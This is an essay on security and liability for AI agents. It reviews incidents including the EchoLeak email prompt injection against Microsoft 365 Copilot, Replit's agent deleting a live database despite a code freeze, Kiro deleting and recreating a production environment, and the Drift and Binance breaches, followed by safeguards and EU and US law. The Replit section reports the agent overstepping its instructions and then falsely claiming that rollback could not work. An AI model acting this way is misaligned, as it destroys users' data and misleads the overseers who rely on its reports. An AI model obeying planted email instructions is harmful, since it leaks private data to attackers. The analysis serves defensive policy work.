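A flaw called EchoLeak allowed attackers to steal private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot was designed to read emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email during ordinary work, it could collect private data and send it to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. Researchers at the security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft released a fix that June.

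Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft says that attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation, but it rated the potential technical impact as "total" and judged that criminals could automate the attack. CISA's assessment is included in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used business product was vulnerable, but not that anyone lost data.

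Microsoft had built Copilot to follow strict permissions, and the attack got around them by changing how Copilot interpreted what it read. The researchers argued that an email from an outsider should never be able to make Copilot use privileged company data. A customer could have reduced the risk by giving Copilot less to read, but Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so only Microsoft could fix how it handled a hostile email.

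### When the agent makes the mistake

#### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language requests. He told Replit's agent not to change any code without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

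Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", a period in which nobody changes the live system. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports his complaint that Replit had no way to enforce one. His freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's account could still delete the database. If Replit had let him withdraw that permission, the database would have rejected the command whatever the model produced.

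After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. The agent had also produced messages attributing the deletion to panic. These are not a reliable explanation, since a model's account of its own mistake can be as wrong as its account of the rollback. A company needs logs from separate software to find out what an agent did.

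The Stack was more sceptical about the incident, describing the app as a quickly made pet project and noting that Replit's documentation explained the rollback function. This is a fair reply to the more alarming headlines, because Lemkin got his data back and lost mainly time. But Replit promoted its service to people with no coding skills, who may not know to keep a live database separate from the one they experiment on. Lemkin was on a $25-a-month plan plus usage charges, so he was a business customer without the negotiated contract that Salesforce describes.

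Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan changes but not make them. The agent ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models, but Replit, the application vendor, could make both fixes itself without changing the models.

#### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, failed in mainland China. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the outage, which lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire.

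Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the disruption.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Amazon is right that the permissions made the failure possible. The newspaper's sources may also be right that the agent chose to delete the environment, since a person or program still had to use those permissions.

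Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about a second incident. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quoted Amazon as blaming user error "in both instances". Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is at least partly about which division it affected.

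Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The claim would be more convincing with error rates for engineers with and without the tools, especially since Amazon sells such tools to its cloud customers. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

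#### Advice from an outdated page

An AI tool can contribute to an outage even if it has no permission to change anything. In March 2026, after reports that AI-written code had caused several failures on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

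The engineer supplied the permissions in this case. Human approval might not have helped, since the person who would have given it believed the advice. Amazon also said its systems let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Limits on what one employee can change would therefore have reduced the damage, whether the bad idea came from a person or a model.

### When criminals steal the access

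#### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to the companies' other software, including their customer records in Salesforce. Drift made these connections with access tokens it held for each company's systems.

Between March and June 2025, a hacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code. From there the hacker reached Drift's cloud systems and stole tokens that gave access to companies' Salesforce accounts, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that from about 8 to 18 August the hacker used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from those accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other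 systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both could be true, because 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Google researcher Austin Larsen later told The Record that there were at least 700 victims.

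In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, one chatbot vendor held credentials that gave a hacker access to hundreds of companies' data. The hacker did not have to trick the chatbot, so even a perfectly behaved model would not have prevented the theft. Several of those companies, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products themselves. If they could not prevent the theft, a small family business could hardly have done so.

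Some of the harm fell on people outside the contract. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, said that someone had accessed customers' government IDs, Social Insurance numbers and dates of birth but had not stolen any funds. These customers had no contract with Salesloft, and most had probably never heard of Drift.

#### Binance

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance's own findings appear in Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*:

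- **June:** An engineer on the team that ran Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a malicious copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
- **September:** Another engineer was looking for a new job. A fake employer interviewed him and gave him a coding test, which installed malware on his work computer.
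- **20 October:** The hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held a token that allowed its user to install new software on Binance's systems.
- **29 October:** The hackers used the token to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

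In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal said none of them required an AI model.

The hackers could take billions because the stolen token let them install software that reached the wallets, so Segal is probably right that the AI tool was not the reason the theft was so large. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains what permissions the AI tool had or how the hackers used it. It may have acted on their instructions, or it may only have given them a route to the other machines. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it was dissatisfied with the old ones.

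Segal also called this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Drift incident had raised a similar question a year earlier, but there the hacker used the product's tokens rather than the AI itself.

Binance has promised to cover all customer losses, so it should bear the cost if it can pay. By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

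### Protections for agents

#### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limited part of the damage in the Drift theft. The hacker also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that these tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the hacker could not reach anyone else's email at the same companies.

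The retailer could apply the same principle to its email agent. To answer a question about a late parcel, the agent needs the delivery date but not the customer's payment details. The retailer could also cap the number of orders the agent can change in an hour, so that a mistake affects 20 customers instead of 20,000 before someone looks at it. Permissions can have time limits too. Google advised companies affected by the Drift theft to limit how long sessions last, because a thief can use a stolen session only until it expires.

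#### A separate identity for each agent

Kiro acted with its operator's permissions. If an agent has its own account instead, the company can give it fewer rights than the employee who uses it. The company can also see from the logs which of them made a change, and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

Separate accounts create work, however. A company with hundreds of agents has to track hundreds of credentials and remove each one when a project ends.

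#### Approval for acts that nobody can undo

The retailer could require an employee to approve any action the company cannot reverse, such as a payment or an email to every customer. The email program or the database should enforce the rule, because Lemkin's experience suggests that telling the model to ask first is not enough.

Requiring an employee to approve every action an AI agent takes would be a mistake, because someone who sees 200 requests a day will soon click "yes" without reading them. The employee would protect customers better by reviewing four requests a day carefully.

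In the Binance case, the hackers controlled several engineers' computers, so approval from a colleague's computer might have come from the hackers too. This suggests that the second person should confirm very large payments on a separate device that the first person's computer cannot reach.

#### Logs

The Drift hacker deleted some traces of the searches, but the logs survived, so companies could still check what the hacker had taken. This helped them decide which passwords to change and whom to warn. An agent, or anyone who has taken over its account, should not be able to edit the log of its actions.

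A log is less useful for stopping a fast attack. On the day of the Binance theft, the hackers spent less than three hours preparing and four minutes taking the XRP. An employee who read the logs the next morning would have learned a lot about the theft, but too late to stop it. Software therefore has to detect and block some unusual actions automatically, such as a wallet suddenly sending out most of its contents.

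#### Backups and separate test systems

Replit's rollback function restored a deleted database, so the incident was minor. A company should practise restoring its data before it needs to, because a backup may be incomplete or take days to load. It should also keep the backup where the agent has no permission to delete it.

A separate test system would have protected Lemkin's records even better, since the agent could have deleted a copy without touching the originals. Segal similarly recommends guarding against malicious job tests by running unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Neither precaution can make information secret again once someone has copied it, and Wealthsimple's customers cannot easily change details such as their dates of birth.

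#### Employees who report mistakes

Segal also pointed to a problem that software cannot solve. To report a job interview he suspects was fake, an engineer has to admit that he was looking for another job and ran the test on a company laptop. This gives him a reason to stay quiet while the hackers are at work. Segal did not claim that this happened at Binance. He suggests promising in advance that nobody will be punished for reporting such a mistake, which would cost very little.

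### Can businesses protect themselves better than consumers?

Companies can respond that they have protections consumers lack. The retailer can create a separate account for its agent, require a second employee's approval and pay someone to watch the logs. A person using an agent at home usually connects it to her own email, and has no colleague to approve a payment or security team to call. Cohere was right that employers can control how people use their systems.

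The incidents are a harder test, because they show whether companies used that control and whether it was enough:

| Case | Permission that mattered | Safeguard that failed | Who bore the loss | Who could best fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, fixed in June 2025 | Reading company email, files and chats | Keeping outsiders' text away from private data | Nobody, as far as is known | Microsoft, the vendor |
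| Replit, July 2025 | Deleting a live database | An instruction to the agent not to make changes | The customer, who lost time | Replit, the vendor |
| Drift, August 2025 | Reading customer records at hundreds of companies | The vendor's protection of its tokens | The companies and some of their customers | Salesloft, the vendor |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Changing a live cloud service | Limits on the operator's account | Amazon and possibly users of one service | Amazon, the deployer |
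| Binance, October 2026 | Installing software that could reach the wallets | Security on engineers' computers and limits on deployment | Binance, if it keeps its promise to customers | Binance, the deployer |

Amazon and Binance support the reply only in part. Both could install strong protections, and both strengthened them after something went wrong. Binance had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in the same year, but one successful attack cost it billions. A company's ability to protect a system is therefore weak evidence that the protection is adequate, even when the company has a great deal of expertise and money.

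In the other three cases, the vendor had to make the most important repair. Customers could have reduced the damage by connecting fewer systems or keeping passwords out of their support records, but they could not have changed how Copilot read email or how Salesloft stored tokens. A rule that relied on business customers to protect themselves would not have addressed the main fault in any of these cases.

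Like the incident databases, these five cases cannot show how often AI fails. They probably make companies' protections look worse than they are, because journalists rarely report on mistakes that an agent's narrow permissions prevented.

An AI agent at home can usually reach one person's messages and accounts, while a retailer's agent with broad permissions can reach every customer's. To keep the expected harm the same, the retailer would have to make failures much less likely. If a failure would affect 10,000 people instead of one, and harm each of them equally, it would have to be 10,000 times less likely.

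The case for lighter duties is therefore much stronger for an agent that reads one mailbox and drafts replies for an employee than for one that can change the whole database, even if the same retailer buys both from the same vendor. A regulator could check an agent's permissions and safeguards more easily than a buyer's expertise, by looking at what the agent's account can do and whether the approval rule and the backup work.

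Many of these protections also do more for the company than for the people it deals with. Suppose the retailer lets its hiring tool act as an agent, and the tool wrongly sends rejections to 500 applicants. The retailer can restore its records from a backup in minutes and use the logs to find out what happened, but by the time anyone checks, other people may have taken the jobs.

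## How do current laws divide duties between supplier and business user?

The 500 applicants rejected by a faulty hiring agent would have different rights in Dublin, Denver and Los Angeles. Most of the laws that might help them apply to particular uses of AI. Other AI laws apply according to how powerful the underlying model is, and a few according to who uses the product or who suffers the loss. None of the laws below exempts a supplier just for selling to businesses.

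| Law | What it depends on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use | Apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Use | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's discrimination rules on automated hiring | Use | In force since October 2025 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Use, and the size of the business | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
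| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Model | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Type of chatbot | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Who suffers the loss, and what kind | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
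| California AB 316 | Any AI that allegedly caused harm | In force since January 2026 |

### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. When a retailer uses a hiring tool that a vendor sells under its own name, the vendor is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer".

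An AI hiring tool can be high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a recruiter has the final say. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a tool that sorts candidates into groups such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Software that schedules interviews, checks a professional licence against an official register or organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt from the high-risk rules. The Act therefore already leaves much ordinary business software out of those rules, regardless of who buys it.

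Article 16, *Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems*, lists the vendor's duties. The vendor must meet technical requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. It must also run a quality management system, keep records and put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it. For hiring tools, the vendor carries out this assessment itself.

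The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The retailer must:

- follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, and report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities;
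- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- inform applicants that it is using the system on them.

Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that ranks job applicants is therefore not covered. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that member states may require more of public-sector deployers than Article 27 does, but not of providers, whose duties the Act fully harmonises.

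The Act is stricter with business users than with consumers in one respect. DATUREX's *Recital 13* reproduces the Act's explanation that "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A retailer that uses AI to rank cashiers therefore has deployer duties that a parent who asks a chatbot to rank babysitters does not.

#### When the customer becomes the provider

A business customer can take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. Under *Article 25* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), this happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer subscribed to a general-purpose assistant and set it up to rank applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16.

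The assistant's original supplier would then have to give the retailer technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. But a supplier escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A large retailer's lawyers would probably notice it, but a family firm might miss it and end up with a provider's duties and no help in meeting them.

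The hiring tool's vendor is in a better position, because it must have a written agreement with the company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs to comply with the Act. This duty covers general-purpose models even when the developer releases them under an open-source licence. Since the 2026 amendments, companies can face fines for breaching these duties to cooperate.

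The roles may still be hard to assign. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's categories. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product. For example, if a consultancy fine-tuned the hiring tool's model on the retailer's past hires, the parties would have to work out whether that was a substantial modification and who had made it.

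#### The new timetable

The rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

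If the vendor first sells its tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to later copies unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers the retailer, so an applicant in 2029 might have no right under the Act to know about the tool.

Hiring tools change often, which should limit this exemption, but the amendments do not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design. It probably should, since a new model can change who gets an interview. Until regulators decide, a vendor has some reason to launch early and avoid improvements that would bring its product under the rules.

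### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement, SB 26-189, as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

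Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and healthcare. 葉 (2026) describes how it divides duties between developers and deployers in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The developer, which for the hiring tool would be the vendor, must give deployers information about intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and proper operation. The deployer must keep records and notify people before using the tool on them. If the outcome is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. The person can also correct inaccurate data and request meaningful human review.

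In discrimination cases under state law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. This division seems fair. A vendor would be liable for a biased rating of cashiers, but not if a retailer used the rating to decide whom to dismiss and the vendor had never intended that use.

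An applicant cannot sue under SB 26-189. The state attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The applicant could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim, but if the retailer's only violation was failing to notify her, she would depend on the attorney general to act.

The start date is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement has been suspended after xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenged the earlier law in court. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, was still advising companies in late November to prepare for 1 January. The attorney general's office had not finished its detailed rules when it held a hearing in late October.

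### California's two sets of hiring rules

California regulates automated hiring through discrimination law and privacy law. The state's Civil Rights Council wrote the discrimination rules, which prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates against a protected group. Under these rules, an employer's "agent" can include a company that screens applicants for the employer, with or without software. The rules therefore give applicants a way to bring claims against the vendor, similar to the one the court accepted in *Mobley*.

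Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years. If an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. The rules do not directly require testing, but a retailer that has done none will have a weaker defence.

The privacy rules come from the agency that enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act, which counts job applicants who live in California as consumers. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs and other important matters. A business that uses such technology must notify people in advance, explain on request how it reached a decision about them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

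A tool falls outside these requirements if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter reads only the 30 top-ranked résumés out of 600, the other 570 applicants have a good argument that the tool decided for them, and the most reason to want an explanation.

Small businesses are often exempt. The privacy law mainly covers companies that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or trade in large amounts of personal data, so it applies to the national retailer but probably not to the family firm with three shops. The exemption spares the family firm some cost, but its applicants lose a protection even though small firms are the least able to test the tool.

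### Laws that depend on the model

The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to the developer, whoever its customers are. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Selling API access to banks and offering a public chatbot both count as placing a model on the market.

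All developers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documentation, although some open-source models are exempt. The EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), lists an annex to the Act on the information a developer must give to companies that build its model into their own systems. Those companies are the developer's business customers, so this duty would make little sense if selling to businesses brought an exemption.

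Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon.

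SB 53 treats a model as "deployed" when the developer makes it available to a third party, which includes a business customer. A large developer's duty to publish a frontier AI framework begins when it trains the model, so the duty applies even if only its own staff use the model.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. It has no exemption for developers that sell only to businesses either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The AI Law Tracker lists it as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

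A developer like Cohere might fall below one of these thresholds because it used less computing power or earned less revenue. A consumer company of the same size would fall below it too.

### Laws that depend on the user or the loss

#### SB 243 and workplace chatbots

California's SB 243 comes closest to giving business suppliers the exemption they want. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

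The law exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. The invoice tool and a bank chatbot that only answers questions about accounts are therefore exempt. These exemptions give NetChoice and other trade groups much of what they asked for in the debate over companion chatbots.

But the exemption depends on what the bot does, not on how its operator obtained it. A company that buys a model under a business contract and turns it into a virtual boyfriend has all the duties of an operator. Because the exemption includes the word "only", a shop's customer-service bot could lose it if the bot also kept lonely customers company.

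#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a company cannot use the directive to recover its own losses.

Suppose an AI system in the retailer's warehouse steers a robot into a worker and a rack of coats. The worker can claim against the robot's manufacturer, even though her employer bought the robot. If a faulty AI component caused the accident, she may also be able to claim against the component's supplier. The retailer cannot claim for the coats under the directive, because it is a company and because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, such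 as a customer database, but the loss of someone's family photographs could count.

The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the worker. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link that would be excessively difficult for her to prove. These rules would help someone who has no access to the vendor's tests.

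The directive, however, covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim, so an applicant who is denied a job because of a biased rating has to rely on other law.

#### AB 316 and the autonomous agent

California's AB 316, which matters most for agents, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the retailer's agent sends 500 wrongful rejections, neither the retailer nor the vendor can escape liability just because no employee chose to send them. The rule would also apply to Air Canada's attempt to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot.

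Under AB 316, the applicants still need a valid claim, such as discrimination, and each company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or was less at fault than someone else. The vendor may therefore blame the retailer's settings and the retailer may blame the vendor's model, but neither can put all the blame on the software.

### What these laws leave to contracts

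Suppliers and buyers still negotiate much of their relationship themselves. If the retailer orders too many coats because of a bad forecast, none of these laws gives it a special right to compensation, so it has to rely on its contract and ordinary commercial law. Lawmakers have in effect accepted the suppliers' argument where the losses fall only on the business buyer.

The two companies can also decide who pays for tests, how much notice the vendor gives before it changes the model, and whether the retailer can audit the tool. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers. Free standard terms would be most useful to small vendors, which have little power to negotiate with a large developer.

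But a private contract can do little to change what either company owes to outsiders. The retailer cannot use one to take away an applicant's right to notice. Colorado goes further and bans contracts that indemnify a company for its own discrimination. Without that ban, a vendor that expected its customers to pay for its mistakes would have less reason to prevent them.

### What would the retailer and its suppliers owe an applicant?

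An applicant's rights would differ considerably between the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, and California from January 2027:

| What she might want | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| To know about the tool | The retailer must tell her | The retailer must tell her in advance if the tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
| An explanation | The retailer must give one on request if the decision seriously affects her | The retailer must give one on request, under the same condition as for notice |
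| A person's attention | The retailer must assign a competent person to oversee the tool | The retailer may have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |
| A properly tested tool | The vendor must test and document it | No direct duty to test for bias, but a lack of testing can count against the retailer or vendor in court |
| Compensation for discrimination | A claim under national equality law, usually against the retailer | A claim against the retailer, and against the vendor if it acted as the retailer's agent |

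Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, which *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes as a right to learn the main factors behind a decision. The Act does not entitle them to a new decision, though EU data-protection law generally lets people request human intervention if a significant decision about them was fully automated.

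California's exception for hiring tools is fairly generous to employers. The retailer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant would struggle to challenge the retailer's reliance on the exception, because the retailer and the vendor hold the evidence about whether the tool works.

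The developer of the underlying model normally has no direct duty to the applicant in either place. In the EU, the developer must help the vendor comply, and the vendor's tests should then protect her. If that help is poor, she is unlikely to find out, so regulators will have to check the agreements between the developer and the vendor.

### Industry's objections

#### Cost

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. The higher figure is about €40 per customer for a vendor that sells its tool to 1,000 employers, but about €2,000 per customer for a vendor with only 20, which could put a small vendor out of the market.

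The objection is therefore a good argument for helping small suppliers, whether they sell to businesses or consumers. The 2026 amendments do some of this by letting smaller companies use simplified documentation and scale their quality management to their size, though these companies must still provide the same level of protection.

#### Rules that arrive late

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that Colorado will finish its rules shortly before companies have to follow them and has not published a quantitative estimate of the costs (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, a grace period, or staged deadlines that start with the most important duties, such as meaningful human review.

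Colorado's attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replies that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions. He has a point, since a retailer cannot train recruiters to follow a review process the state has not yet defined. Staged deadlines would be a reasonable compromise because applicants would get one of their most useful rights first.

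EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay have instead urged Colorado to strengthen its draft rules. The EU's postponement also disadvantages job applicants, because employers there can use hiring tools without the Act's duties of notice and oversight for 16 months longer than planned.

#### Duplicated duties

A bank may already have to monitor its systems under financial regulation, and an AI law can require much the same work again. The EU AI Act removes some of this duplication. A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance also satisfies the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. Deployers that have assessed a system under data-protection law can refer to that work in their fundamental-rights assessment instead of repeating it.

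By August 2027 the Commission must also identify which duties for AI in regulated products are already covered by other product-safety laws. It can limit those duties only if the overall level of protection stays the same. This is a sensible way to reduce a supplier's workload, because the people those duties protect should be just as safe.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. The missing standards support part of her criticism, since a later deadline will not help much if companies still don't know how to meet the requirements.

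#### Different rules in different places

A retailer that hires in Dublin, Denver and Los Angeles faces three different tests of whether its hiring tool is covered. In the EU, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. Colorado's law applies if the tool has more than a trivial effect on the decision, though the Chamber wants the state to narrow its draft rules on this point. California's privacy rules apply only if the tool largely replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

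The retailer could avoid part of this problem at almost no cost by telling every applicant about the tool, wherever they live. Having a qualified recruiter review all 570 low-rated résumés would cost much more, so companies have a strong incentive to argue that their tools fall below each threshold.

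## Where should responsibility for oversight sit?

If the retailer's hiring tool rates older applicants too low, the developer, the application vendor and the retailer could each have done something about it. Lawmakers could make one of them responsible for preventing the fault, or divide the work among them by task. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi favoured placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. That is a good starting point, but the company that could fix the fault most cheaply may not know about it, may be unable to see it happening, or may have no money to compensate anyone.

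### The developer, the vendor, the retailer or all three

For a biased rating, the three companies compare roughly as follows:

| | Developer | Vendor | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it know of the risk? | It knows how it trained and tested the model | It can learn how the tool treats applicants at many employers | It knows the job and its own hiring record |
| Can it prevent the harm cheaply? | Yes, if the fault is in the model | Usually, because one correction reaches every customer | Only if the fault is in its own settings or practices |
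| Can it see the harm happening? | It may see résumés and ratings, but not who gets hired | It sees the ratings, but often not how recruiters use them | It sees whom it interviews, but has too few cases to detect small gaps |
| Can it pay? | Usually | Some can, but a start-up may not | A national chain can, but a family firm may not |

Making the developer solely responsible would work well for dangerous capabilities, which the model has no matter who uses it, but badly for hiring. The developer does not know what the job requires or whether a person reads the résumés, and the same model may also be used for unrelated tasks such as sales forecasting. A developer that had to answer for every rejected applicant might forbid hiring uses altogether or demand far more data about applicants than it collects now.

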